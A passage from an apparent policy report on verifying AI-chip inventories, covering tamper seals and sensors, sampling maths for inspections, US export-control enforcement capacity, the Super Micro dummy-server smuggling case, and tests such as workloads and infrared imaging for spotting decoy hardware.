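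Inspectors could also use hidden features. *Security Printing and Seals* describes how banknote designers might include 20 security features without advertising them, then reveal a few at a time as forgers catch up. An inspector could put an unannounced mark on a seal, or seal a second joint without telling the owner. This might work against a smuggler, but under a treaty the owner would probably insist on knowing everything that foreign inspectors attach to its servers, and would have years to find a hidden seal anyway.

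### Servers that need repairs

Legitimate repairs break seals. At the 0.45 per cent annual replacement rate from the Illinois supercomputing centre, a data centre with 100,000 chips would open a server to replace a module more than once a day. Repairs to fans, cables and memory would break more seals unless the seals leave those parts accessible. In the Dell server described earlier, a technician removes the fan cage before reaching the tray of GPUs, so replacing a fan would break a seal on the server's lid but could leave one on the tray's cover intact.

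If repairs break seals every day, a broken seal is weak evidence of cheating. *Security Printing and Seals* describes a similar problem with trucks. Steam-cleaning the engine often breaks the seal on the speed limiter, so drivers know that the police cannot prosecute them on the evidence of a broken seal alone.

Someone the verifier trusts has to witness repairs. The witness would photograph the intact seal, watch the technician work, note the numbers of the modules removed and installed, then fit a new seal and record it for later comparison. The witness has to watch the whole repair because the owner could otherwise alter the server first and have an inspector seal the alteration inside.

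Following the IAEA's rule, the owner's staff could remove the old seal and keep it for the inspector, but only the inspector would apply the new one. To save visits, broken servers could wait in a locked room until a weekly repair session. At 450 module replacements a year, that would be about nine servers a week. Each would be idle for an extra three or four days on average, reducing the data centre's computing time by about 0.03 per cent. If 2 per cent of the servers needed opening every month, though, there would be nearly 60 a week, and a resident inspector would make more sense.

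Liquid cooling limits where a seal can go. A seal under the cold plate would force the owner to shut down and dismantle the server for every inspection. Inspectors could instead seal the outer joints of the tray and leave the coolant connections accessible, but that would not show whether someone had swapped the chip package before inspectors sealed the tray.

Heat can also cause false alarms. White and colleagues built a wire seal filled with coloured beads that turn black when air gets in, which should make tampering obvious even to an untrained inspector. The beads darkened noticeably within four days at 55 and 70 °C. At room temperature, versions with openings for a wire darkened enough within three to four months to look tampered with. The IAEA had asked for a seal that could withstand −50 to 150 °C for up to three years. Any seal for an AI server would need a similar long test in hot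 exhaust air.

### A sealed box for AI chips

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne proposed starting with an enclosure that data centres could add to existing AI hardware. They expect it to provide a minimum level of tamper evidence within one to three years, with two to ten person-years of work. The developers would study how data centres handle security and maintenance, test the most promising methods under realistic conditions, and have outside experts attack the result. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne would accept an added cost of 1 to 2 per cent in typical circumstances, or 5 per cent if regulations required it.

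A box that holds more chips is likely to need opening more often for repairs. At the Illinois replacement rate, the annual chance that a box contains a failed module rises from about 3.5 per cent for one eight-chip server to about 28 per cent for a rack of 72 chips. Operators could include spare chips and leave failed ones inside. At that rate, a rack with four spares would have about a 97 per cent chance of keeping 72 working chips for five years, though other parts could still fail. Petrie and Aarne expect spares to be easier to use in racks where every chip connects through central switches than in Google's grid-like systems, where one failed chip complicates the routing.

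A larger box is also easier to design, because it does not have to fit tightly around a particular chip. But one successful break-in exposes every chip inside, and there is more surface to check.

Cooling is probably the hardest part. Nvidia's B200 can give off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater. A barrier between the chip and its cooler must be very thin and conduct heat well. If the box surrounds both, air or liquid has to pass through its walls. Petrie and Aarne suggest forcing air through a metal foam that blocks any straight path for a tool. For liquid, they suggest a closed loop inside the box that passes its heat to a second loop outside.

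They expect the best existing enclosures to be very difficult to beat, but think a state could probably do it, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. O'Gara and colleagues point out that AI chips may stay in use for only about three years, which would limit the time for finding and using an attack if each new generation fixes the known weaknesses.

### Sensors that react to tampering

A seal records a break-in for an inspector to find later. An active sensor can detect one as it happens and raise an alarm, erase secret keys or disable the chip. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough for checking past behaviour, since inspectors can find the damage afterwards. They think the hardware must be able to disable itself when a state might openly break a promise about future use.

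One established sensor is a fine mesh of conductors in the enclosure's walls. Cutting or drilling through the mesh changes its electrical resistance or capacitance, which a circuit inside can measure. The circuit can also calculate a secret key from the mesh's natural irregularities, so damaging the mesh destroys the key even if the power is off. Makers of small security computers already sell tamper-responsive enclosures, but these designs would need changes to fit AI chips and carry away their heat.

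Radio can monitor a larger space. A transmitter sends a signal through the closed case, where it bounces off the components, and a receiver compares the result with an earlier recording. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, tested this on a working desktop computer by inserting a needle 0.3 millimetres thick through 250 holes in its lid. Using a band of radio frequencies 7 gigahertz wide, the system detected the needle at every position without a false alarm. With a band 20 megahertz wide, which would be easier to fit within radio regulations, it missed 77 per cent of the insertions. The case also contained a panel with adjustable reflections, which the researchers had kept at one setting during this test. When they tried 50 random settings at the same frequency, the system missed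 between 36 and 70 per cent of the insertions, depending on the setting.

Moving fans can disturb the signal, so they could trigger false alarms in an air-cooled server. Researchers had already used the technique to monitor a whole rack-mounted server, which is closer to the equipment in an AI data centre. Both sides in a treaty would also have to trust the sensor's electronics.

False alarms are expensive when the sensor destroys hardware. If each of 12,500 servers had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year, and each alarm disabled all eight of the server's chips, the data centre would lose about 1,000 chips a year, more than twice as many as it would replace at the Illinois failure rate.

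## Inspecting a sample of chips

An inspector at a data centre with 10,000 AI chips has time to examine only some of them. How many depends on how small a share of missing or swapped chips the inspector needs to be able to find. Call that share f, and let d be the probability that an inspector who examines a missing or swapped chip notices the problem. A chip chosen at random then exposes the cheating with probability fd, and n chips in a row all fail to expose it with probability (1 − fd)^n. For confidence p of finding at least one case, that last probability can be no more than 1 − p. Solving for n gives

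n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − fd)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table shows the result for 95 per cent confidence, rounded up.

| Share missing or swapped (f) | Chance of noticing each case (d) | Chips to examine (n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1 | 29 |
| 1 per cent | 1 | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 1 | 2,995 |
| 1 per cent | 0.5 | 598 |
| 1 per cent | 0.1 | 2,995 |
| 1 per cent | 0 | No number is enough |

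Here 95 per cent confidence means that if 1 per cent of the chips were missing, a sample of 299 would include at least one of the missing chips at least 19 times in 20. It does not mean that an owner who passes is 95 per cent likely to be honest.

The required sample size hardly depends on the total number of chips if the share of missing chips stays the same. A sample of 299 is enough for 10,000 chips or 10 million. A very small site needs a slightly smaller sample, because the inspector never examines the same chip twice. With 1,000 chips and ten missing, 258 is enough.

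The total number of chips matters much more if the verifier wants to detect a fixed number of missing chips. In 2023, CNAS used the same formula, with d equal to 1, to calculate how many inspections would detect the smuggling of 10,000 chips, enough for a large AI cluster. For a million exported chips and 90 per cent confidence, the answer was 229 inspections every six months, or about 460 a year. If the registry covered all of the roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips now in the world, the same target would take about 9,300 inspections a year. Enforcing export controls would take fewer, since many of those chips never left the United States.

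Smuggling on the scale that Epoch AI estimates would be much easier to find. If 3 per cent of registered chips had gone missing, 99 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, provided the owners had no convincing substitutes to show. Getting a complete registry to sample from, and access to the chips on it, is harder.

### Good forgeries and false alarms

An owner who has sold a chip without replacing it will almost certainly fail the check if an inspector asks to see it, so d is close to 1. A forgery lowers d. If inspectors notice only one in 100 of the forgeries they examine, they would need about 30,000 checks to find a 1 per cent fraud, which is three times the number of chips in a 10,000-chip data centre. Even if they examined every chip there, they would have only a 63 per cent chance of noticing at least one of the 100 forgeries.

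An inspector may therefore do better to examine fewer chips more carefully. Suppose there is time for either 300 quick looks that catch 5 per cent of forgeries or 30 thorough examinations that catch 90 per cent. If 1 per cent of the chips are forged, the quick looks have about a 14 per cent chance of finding at least one forgery, and the thorough examinations about 24 per cent.

The formula also assumes that noticing one forgery is independent of noticing the next, which may be wrong if the owner made all the forgeries the same way. If there is an even chance that inspectors know how to recognise the method, examining 598 chips gives them about a 50 per cent chance of success, not 95 per cent. Examining more chips would not help, but a second kind of test might, such as reading the number fused into the die on some of them.

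No measurement of d for AI chips appears to have been published. A verifier could estimate it by mixing known fakes into training inspections without telling the inspectors. If the inspectors found 18 out of 20 fakes, d would probably be between 68 and 99 per cent, but only for the kinds of forgery the verifier had thought to make.

Genuine marks also fail sometimes. If 2 per cent of them do, 299 checks produce about six false alarms, and an honest owner has only a 0.2 per cent chance of getting none. If the verifier accused only owners with 12 or more failures, it would wrongly accuse an honest owner about 2 per cent of the time, but it would catch an owner who had swapped 1 per cent of the chips less than one time in five. Inspectors therefore have to find out why each mark failed.

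### The 2023 estimate of 232 inspectors

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) worked out how many inspectors it would take to monitor all the world's chips. The inspectors would have to detect forbidden training runs, which is harder than confirming that chips are present. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the AI model in their memory, and inspectors would look for these snapshots in a random sample of chips. In the formula above, f would be the share of the world's chips that took part in the run, and d the chance that one of those chips had saved an incriminating snapshot.

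Shavit assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100 and saving a snapshot every ten days on average. The goal was a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. About 1,300 such chips could complete that run in a month, so f, the share of chips used in the run, would be roughly 1 in 7,900. The chance that one of those chips saved a snapshot during the run, d, would be 95 per cent. Inspectors would have to sample about 19,000 chips every 30 days, or 232,000 a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021.

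Some of these assumptions have since changed:

- **Number of chips.** The world now has about twice as many as Shavit assumed. If everything else stayed the same, this would double the work to roughly 470,000 samples and 470 inspectors.
- **Size of training runs.** The largest runs have grown well past 10^25 operations. A rule aimed only at runs of 10^26 or more would need about a tenth as many samples.
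- **Efficiency.** Better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less computing. If the rule is meant to catch a fixed level of capability, the threshold has to fall and the number of samples has to rise.

The workload of 1,000 chips a year per inspector, or about four per working day, is also a guess. Shavit thought inspectors were more likely to manage it if owners sent chips to a central place. CNAS expected each chip to take less than ten minutes of staff time, but that covered only checking its identity and looking for tampering. Shavit's inspectors would also have to retrieve the logs, which depend on special firmware. The estimate is still a useful rough guide, since it suggests that a worldwide scheme would need hundreds of inspectors, not tens of thousands.

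### Choosing the chips late and at random

The formula works only if every registered chip has the same chance of selection. If the owner chooses the sample, it will show 299 genuine chips and the inspector will learn nothing about the others. Telling the owner in advance which chips were randomly selected is almost as bad. An owner with 100 forged chips among 10,000 could expect about three of them in a sample of 299, and a week's warning might be enough to bring back the originals or prepare three better forgeries.

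The verifier should fix the list of chips first, draw the sample afterwards, and name the selected chips as late as possible. Fixing the list stops an owner from reporting a chip as scrapped once the inspector has asked for it. In a treaty, each side may distrust the other's random numbers, but they can make the draw together. Each side writes down a long secret number and gives the other a hash of it. They then reveal both numbers, check them against the hashes and use the sum to select the chips. The hashes stop either side from changing its number after seeing the other's. If the owner refuses to reveal its number, the verifier should treat that as a refused inspection.

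Existing export checks give more warning than this. Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* says that the foreign company receives a letter from the US embassy or consulate, or hears from its own government, and that the letter identifies the transactions being checked. Access can also be slow. *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push* reports that House members asked about delays to checks in China at a hearing in February 2026. David Peters, the official in charge of export enforcement, had "not yet seen evidence" of long obstruction but agreed that delays of a year did not seem reasonable.

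If inspectors name all the chips when the visit begins, an owner secretly using some registered chips at another site could still have time to bring back the ones on the list before they are checked. At ten minutes each, 299 chips take about 50 hours, or more than six working days, plus the time to open the servers. Releasing the list in batches of ten would leave the owner only about two hours for each batch, and inspectors could also watch the loading docks.

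An owner can also fool a simple count by moving chips between sites. Suppose an owner has registered 1,000 chips at each of two sites but has sold 500 from the second. Inspectors count 1,000 at the first site on Monday. The owner drives 500 of those to the second site on Tuesday night, and inspectors count 1,000 there on Thursday. Serial numbers make this harder, because the 500 chips would need new labels to match the second site's list, and random-pattern marks would make it even harder. The simplest remedy is to visit both sites on the same day, or to seal the first site's exits until the second visit is over. Owners can still move chips legitimately if they register each move before the chips leave and the inspector can ask to see them when they arrive.

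In a data centre with eight chips to a server, a random sample of 299 chips out of 10,000 would be spread over about 270 of the 1,250 servers. Opening 38 servers and examining all 304 chips in them would be much less disruptive, but owners may have sold whole servers, which this method is less likely to detect. If 1 per cent of the servers were missing, a sample of 38 would include a missing one only about 32 per cent of the time. To detect that kind of diversion reliably, inspectors have to select 299 servers, though they could examine just one chip in each.

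Sampling each company separately leaves another gap. Shavit points out that a government could have many firms each contribute too few chips to a forbidden project to be detected. Drawing one sample from all the firms' chips together deals with this, but it takes more inspections. CNAS suggests checking high-risk buyers more often and exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer, as long as such purchases remain a small part of the market. The exemption would save work, but a smuggler could split a large order among many small buyers.

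### An inspection visit

Avellar and Grunewald describe how BIS, or auditors accredited by it, could inspect a data centre under US export controls. Before the visit, the company sends the export licence, a statement of what the chips are for, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and the shipping and receiving records. It also sends the names and credentials of the people who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors check those credentials on arrival, because in the Super Micro case one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

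Inside, the inspectors compare the number of chips with the number reported to BIS. They then read the serial numbers on a random sample and compare them with the company's records for each rack. They also check the labels for signs of tampering and test whether the equipment works. If the hardware has random-pattern marks or seals, the inspectors would photograph them at this stage to compare with the enrolment pictures.

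The comparison depends on an accurate list, and BIS does not have a very good one. Its licence applications and export filings record what a company has bought over time, not what is in the building today. Avellar and Grunewald suggested requiring inventories like those BIS demanded from "Data Center Validated End Users", approved foreign operators who had to report twice a year. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a rule in force since 19 November 2026 has since abolished the Data Center Validated End User authorisation.

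A visit can be useful even without a list. If a company has supposedly received tens of thousands of chips but its building has space or power for only a few hundred, inspectors can spot a problem without reading any serial numbers.

The inspectors finish by photographing the equipment, with the time and location recorded in each file, and saving images of the matching inventory pages. Their report lists the chips they verified, any discrepancies, the company's explanations and the recommended next steps. BIS could use the report to plan another visit or decide whether to renew a licence.

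### Cameras, video tours and chips by post

Avellar and Grunewald also describe three ways to check chips without sending an inspector. They rated all four methods by judgement rather than by testing. A "high" rating means smugglers, shell companies and well-funded buyers with links to a state would find the method difficult to evade. A "medium" rating means a sophisticated opponent could evade it.

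| Method | Rated effectiveness | Access the owner has to give | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Expensive, and the owner can stage what inspectors see |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Synthetic video can replace the real feed |
| Directed video walkthrough | Medium | Relatively invasive | The owner's staff hold the camera |
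| Return of named chips | High | Relatively invasive | The owner can send a replica or a chip with a swapped number |

The high rating for on-site inspection depends on how thorough the inspection is. Given the alleged use of dummy servers in the Super Micro case, a visit spent only counting boxes and reading labels would probably deserve a lower one. Because visits are costly, Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports and use remote location checks to help decide where to send inspectors.

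Fixed cameras can watch a hall continuously. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each one within view of another, so that anyone who interferes with a camera is recorded by another. Each camera would have a digital certificate to identify it and would send encrypted video directly to the auditor. Laser scanners could monitor the same area, as they do at some nuclear sites, so a cheater would have to fool two kinds of sensor at once. The IAEA's purpose-built cameras are not sold to data centres. Avellar and Grunewald found a commercial model that might be suitable, but could not confirm that it records the time and location in its video. A camera in the aisle cannot read the number on a module inside a closed server.

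In a video walkthrough, one of the owner's employees carries the camera and an auditor gives directions. The auditor can choose the route, ask for a particular server to be opened, or have the employee hold up a code the auditor has just made up. As with still photographs, such requests rule out old recordings but may not stop software that generates new images. The auditor also can't scratch a label or feel whether a seal is loose.

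In the third method, BIS selects serial numbers from a registry and gives the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips by an established courier to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff check each chip and return it. In the CNAS version of the plan, BIS would select new chips every two weeks and return them within a day or two, and it could lend owners replacements from a stock of 100. The requests go to every site at once, so an owner cannot present the same chip for two sites. Foreign inspectors also do not have to enter a data centre.

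The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. CNAS assumed that sending a chip from China or Russia in time would be too difficult or too easy to detect. That seems optimistic for a 48-hour deadline, since a flight from southern China to Singapore takes about four hours and couriers already carry chip packages across the border between Hong Kong and Shenzhen. A courier's receipt shows only where someone handed over the parcel, so the chip could have been elsewhere the day before. The owner would still need the buyer to shut down a server and return the right chip each time, which would be harder if requests were frequent and the deadline were 24 hours.

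The offices that receive the chips would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a swapped serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

### When a chip does not match

Neither CNAS nor Avellar and Grunewald explain how to distinguish accidental damage from cheating. The marks and records do allow some useful comparisons.

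| What the inspector finds | Possible innocent explanation | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is absent | Repair, scrapping or a move | A registry entry from before the draw, and the chip itself |
| The number is wrong | A replaced module or a clerical error | The repair record, and the numbers on the server and die |
| The pattern partly matches | Scratches or harsh cleaning | Whether the surviving flakes are still in their original places |
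| The pattern does not match at all | A replaced cover or a mixed-up enrolment picture | A search of the other enrolment pictures, and the number on the die |
| The seal is broken | A repair or a knock | The repair witness's photographs, and a check of the parts behind the seal |

Damage usually removes part of a pattern and leaves the rest unchanged. If a technician scrapes off half of a glitter mark, the remaining flakes should still be in the positions recorded at enrolment. A complete set of flakes in the wrong positions is much harder to explain by wear.

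If a mark also fails a second reading, preferably taken with another camera, both sides should photograph the chip and seal it in place before anyone cleans, repairs or removes it. The owner can then explain the failure, but the inspector should check the explanation against records made before the draw, because an owner can write a false repair record in a few minutes. If doubt remains, the inspector should use a stronger test, such as examining the mark under a microscope or reading the chip's identity electronically.

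Some cases will remain uncertain, so inspectors need a third result besides pass and fail. If they passed every damaged mark with a plausible excuse, a cheater could make a poor forgery and scratch it. Excusing half of all forgeries as damage halves d and raises the necessary sample from 299 to 598. If inspectors instead treated every damaged mark as cheating, honest owners would face about six accusations per inspection and might well stop cooperating. Inspectors should keep each unresolved chip on record, give it a new mark and check it again at the next visit. They can also compare the rate of unresolved cases with the rate at similar data centres. An owner whose rate is three times as high should have to explain why, even if each case looks innocent.

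US export controls already have a status of this kind. Diaz Trade Law explains that BIS can put a foreign company on its Unverified List when BIS can't complete a check, without finding that the company did anything wrong. Exporters shipping to that company then lose certain licence exemptions and need an extra statement for each shipment. If the check is still incomplete after 60 days because the host government is blocking it, BIS begins the process of adding the company to its stricter Entity List. This gives the company and its government a reason to get the check completed, without BIS having to prove smuggling.

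CNAS lists three possible responses when chips fail inspection or do not arrive: investigating the current and previous owners, visiting the owner's site, and temporarily barring the owner from buying more. These responses are not automatic. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that US and Singaporean authorities made an on-site check in June 2025 as part of their investigation of suspected chip diversion by the company Megaspeed. BIS did not add the company to the Entity List until 23 November 2026. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, a former Commerce Department employee alleged that enforcement officers had found suspicious activity at sites in South-East Asia where Nvidia chips had arrived, and that their directors did nothing about it.

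### How many inspections BIS can carry out

BIS made 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The total was about 1,000 in 2021. The checks cover every kind of controlled product, not only chips, and all but 54 of those in 2025 took place after shipment. A 2026 audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general found that such checks covered less than 1 per cent of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong.

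Export control officers at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88 per cent of the 2025 checks. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) put their number at 12 that June, and a congresswoman said at the February 2026 hearing that there were only 11. With 11 or 12 officers, each would have made around 140 checks in a year. But according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, the government's latest budget request would increase the number abroad from 25 to more than 65. The figure of 25 may include unfilled posts, because according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), only about a dozen of the bureau's special agents worked overseas in late November.

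The 9,300 chip inspections a year calculated earlier would be about five times as many as all the checks BIS made in 2025. The comparison is rough, since one visit can cover many chips and inspecting a chip sent by post takes much less time than a visit. CNAS's plan for inspecting returned chips had 33 staff, three in a central office and one in each of 30 offices abroad, who could inspect up to 30,000 chips a year.

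In 2023 CNAS estimated that this plan would have fixed costs of about $10.8 million a year, nearly all for staff, and that each inspection would add $200. The total would be about $10.9 million for 500 inspections and $12.7 million for 9,300. The average cost would fall from nearly $22,000 per chip to less than $1,400, so there is little reason to keep the sample small once the offices exist. The larger programme would use about 3 per cent of the $450 million the government has requested for BIS in 2027. A pilot that used existing inspectors might cost less than $1 million, mostly to set up the registry.

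Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the larger budget would give BIS enough resources, and want accredited private auditors to do much of the work. No accreditation system exists yet. An auditor paid by the owner may also be reluctant to find anything wrong, so BIS would need to re-examine some of the chips itself.

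## Decoys and swapped hardware

An inspector can find the right number on every chip in the sample and still be looking at the wrong hardware, because the owner may have put the numbers on decoys or replaced what was inside the marked parts. The best-documented example is the Super Micro case, in which US prosecutors accuse three men of a scheme involving about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers.

### The Super Micro case

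Super Micro is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the allegations. A company in South-East Asia bought the servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming they were for its own use. Super Micro shipped them through Taiwan, and a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. Servers worth at least $510 million took this route over a few weeks in April and May 2025. The indictment calls the buyer "Company-1", while Engadget, citing Bloomberg,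 identifies it as Bangkok-based OBON.

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew. They put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-centre space.

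The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of the real ones. Super Micro's auditors visited one warehouse in August 2025, and the Commerce Department planned an inspection for that December. Before the officials came, Sun and a broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and attach serial-number stickers, and put the dummies back in Super Micro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. Prosecutors say Sun then lied to the officials, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸*. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

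Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026) and Engadget report that the stickers came from genuine servers. The Justice Department's announcement mentions removing and attaching stickers but doesn't say where they came from. The genuine servers had allegedly left for China by then, so the footage may show the men relabelling dummies from the August audit to match the servers the Commerce officials had asked to see. They could have used newly printed copies of the stickers for this.

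Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The court will sentence Sun in September 2027. The plea was part of a deal, but *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* (Tom's Hardware) notes that any cooperation terms remain undisclosed, so it is unclear whether Sun will testify.

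Sun's plea establishes his guilt on those counts but does not prove the charges against the others. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. The court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that Singapore is also investigating and that its home affairs ministry complained in November that the company had given only limited cooperation, which the company disputes.

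### Which measures would have exposed the dummies

If the allegations are accurate, engraved numbers would have slowed the fraud but probably not stopped it. Engravings cannot be removed with a hair dryer, but people who could obtain thousands of replica servers could also have engraved the right numbers on them.

**A random pattern on each module** would have been much more effective than a sticker, which still works after someone peels it off and puts it on a dummy. A well-bonded patch of flakes in epoxy tends to break up when someone tries to remove it. The forgers would have had to copy eight patterns for each eight-chip server, flake by flake. But the inspectors would have had to open the servers to read the patterns, and they might have noticed the dummies then anyway.

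A seal put on each server at the factory would have travelled to China with the server. The inspectors could then have noticed that the dummies had no seals, or ones that did not match the enrolment pictures. This would have worked only if the seals were hard to move, and many seals can be removed and reattached in a minute or two. A seal fixing each server to a rack would have been better evidence, but these servers were supposedly still in boxes in a warehouse.

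A larger sample would have added little. If nearly every server in the warehouse was a dummy, the first one the inspectors chose was almost certain to be a dummy too, and the difficulty was recognising it. If each quick look had an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing a dummy, the inspectors would have needed 59 looks to be 95 per cent confident of exposing one, so opening one server properly would have been quicker.

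A power-on test would have exposed a non-working replica at the first attempt. The main obstacle is electricity. Eight of Nvidia's B200 chips can together draw 9.6 kilowatts, before counting the fans and other parts, and an ordinary warehouse may not be able to supply that. Inspectors could escort a few servers to a data centre for testing. They would have to choose the servers themselves, because a smuggler could keep two or three genuine ones for demonstrations.

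Officials also told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space its purchases needed. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly nation was not a "red flag". AI chips lose value quickly, so thousands of them sitting in boxes for months are a good reason to open the boxes, even though a new company may well buy servers before its building is ready.

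### A genuine mark on the wrong hardware

Random patterns would not have helped if the smugglers had kept the marked part. If each server had a glitter patch on its lid, they could have fitted the lid to a dummy in a few minutes and shipped the real server to China with a plain replacement lid. A patch on the module's heat sink or rear plate would have the same weakness, because the smugglers would only need to keep that part instead.

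A patch on the module's circuit board is harder to get around, because the smuggler has to desolder the package that holds the processor and its memory. A workshop that can do this could solder a dead package of the same model in its place and sell the working one. Large owners get a steady supply of dead packages from routine repairs.

A patch that runs over the edge of the package and onto the board would tie the package to that board, since heating or lifting the package should disturb the patch. The cooler would have to leave room for the patch, and the resin would have to stay hard next to a hot chip. The patch would not reveal that a processor had failed or was already not working at enrolment, so the inspector would also have to test the hardware itself.

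### Checking what is inside

Some of these tests need only a weighing scale, while others require taking the server apart. The times in the table are rough estimates, because nobody seems to have published trials of these checks on AI servers.

| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss | Time per server | What it may reveal to the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing | An empty shell | Added ballast, dead chips | Minutes in a crate, longer in a rack | Almost nothing |
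| Powering on | Missing or dead chips | A small computer that reports chips that are not there | 10 to 20 minutes | Stored data, unless the owner removes the drives |
| Known workload | Missing, dead or slower chips | Another working chip of the same model | About 10 minutes more | Little, if the drives are out and the memory is clear |
| Power draw | A decoy that uses too little electricity | A decoy with heaters in it | Minutes | How busy the chips are, if measured during normal work |
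| X-ray | An empty package or a die of the wrong size | Dead chips, different circuits on a die of the same size | An hour or more, mostly for dismantling | The chip's construction, but no data |
| Infrared imaging | A chip of a different design | Dead chips, very small alterations | An hour or more, mostly for dismantling | The layout of the circuits, but no data |

Weighing is a good first check for crates. A large AI server weighs more than 100 kilograms, so an empty case would be obvious, but a forger can bolt in steel plates to match the weight. Weighing also cannot detect whether someone has removed memory from a chip, because each memory stack weighs only a fraction of a gram.

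An inspector can expose a simple replica by switching the server on, but a better decoy could contain a cheap computer programmed to list eight H100s on the screen. The inspector therefore also needs to run a workload on the chips.

The work could be a long chain of matrix multiplications, the main operation in AI models. Multiplying two matrices of 65,536 rows and columns takes about 2 × 65,536³, or 5.6 × 10^14, operations. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 2 × 10^15 operations a second for 8-bit whole numbers, so one multiplication takes about 0.28 seconds at full speed. If each result determines the next pair of matrices, a chain of 2,000 takes an H100 at least nine minutes, and a chip a tenth as fast needs more than an hour and a half. The verifier can run the same chain on a genuine H100 beforehand and bring the answer for comparison.

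The starting numbers have to stay secret until the test begins, or the owner could work out the answer in advance. All eight chips should run different chains at the same time, so one real chip cannot do the work of the other seven. Inspectors should also unplug the network cables, because the server could otherwise pass the task to real chips elsewhere.

A correct answer that arrives on time is strong evidence that the server contains chips of the right speed. It doesn't show which individual chips they are, because any two working H100s should produce the same result. To identify a chip, the inspector still needs the mark or a cryptographic challenge that only the registered chip can answer.

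For the test, the owner has to interrupt its work and let an inspector's program run on its server. Restarting the server with blank memory and no drives should protect most secrets. Under a treaty, the owner would probably also want to examine the program first and afterwards keep or destroy the drive it came on.

Measuring the power draw is less intrusive, because a meter can clamp around the supply cable without opening the server. A power reading alone is easy to fake, because five 2-kilowatt household heaters draw about as much power as eight B200s. The measurement works better when taken while the server runs the known workload. If the correct answers arrive while the server draws hardly any power, the computing is happening somewhere else.

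### X-rays and infrared

The outside of a package is poor evidence of its contents. The hardware designer Andrew Huang once used acid to open a set of memory cards with the same Kingston 2GB label and found a wide variety of chips inside. X-ray and infrared images can show whether a package contains the right kind of chip, even if the chip doesn't work. Huang's *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (bunniestudios, 2023) describes the memory cards and an infrared method for looking inside a chip without destroying it.

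Silicon is nearly transparent to the X-rays that airports use for luggage, so an X-ray picture can show the size of a die and the metal connections around it, but little about the circuits. X-ray ptychography can map individual transistors without damaging the chip, but it needs a light source the size of a building. An owner would have to send the chip away and trust everyone who handled it on the journey.

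Huang's method uses infrared light. Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres, and an ordinary digital camera without its infrared filter can detect some light in that range. Huang lights the back of the die with 1,070-nanometre lamps. The light passes through the silicon, reflects off the lowest layers of metal and returns to the camera. An inspection camera costing about $180 can show the main blocks of the chip.

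The method works on a chip that is already soldered to a board if the back of the silicon is exposed. Some high-performance packages leave it bare so that the cooler can touch it. On an AI chip in such a package, a technician would first have to remove the cooler and clean off the thermal paste. Taking the pictures would be quicker than this preparation. The H100's die covers 814 square millimetres. At 1.67 micrometres per pixel, the resolution of one of Huang's pictures, a 24-megapixel camera would need at least 13 shots to cover the die, and each exposure takes several seconds.

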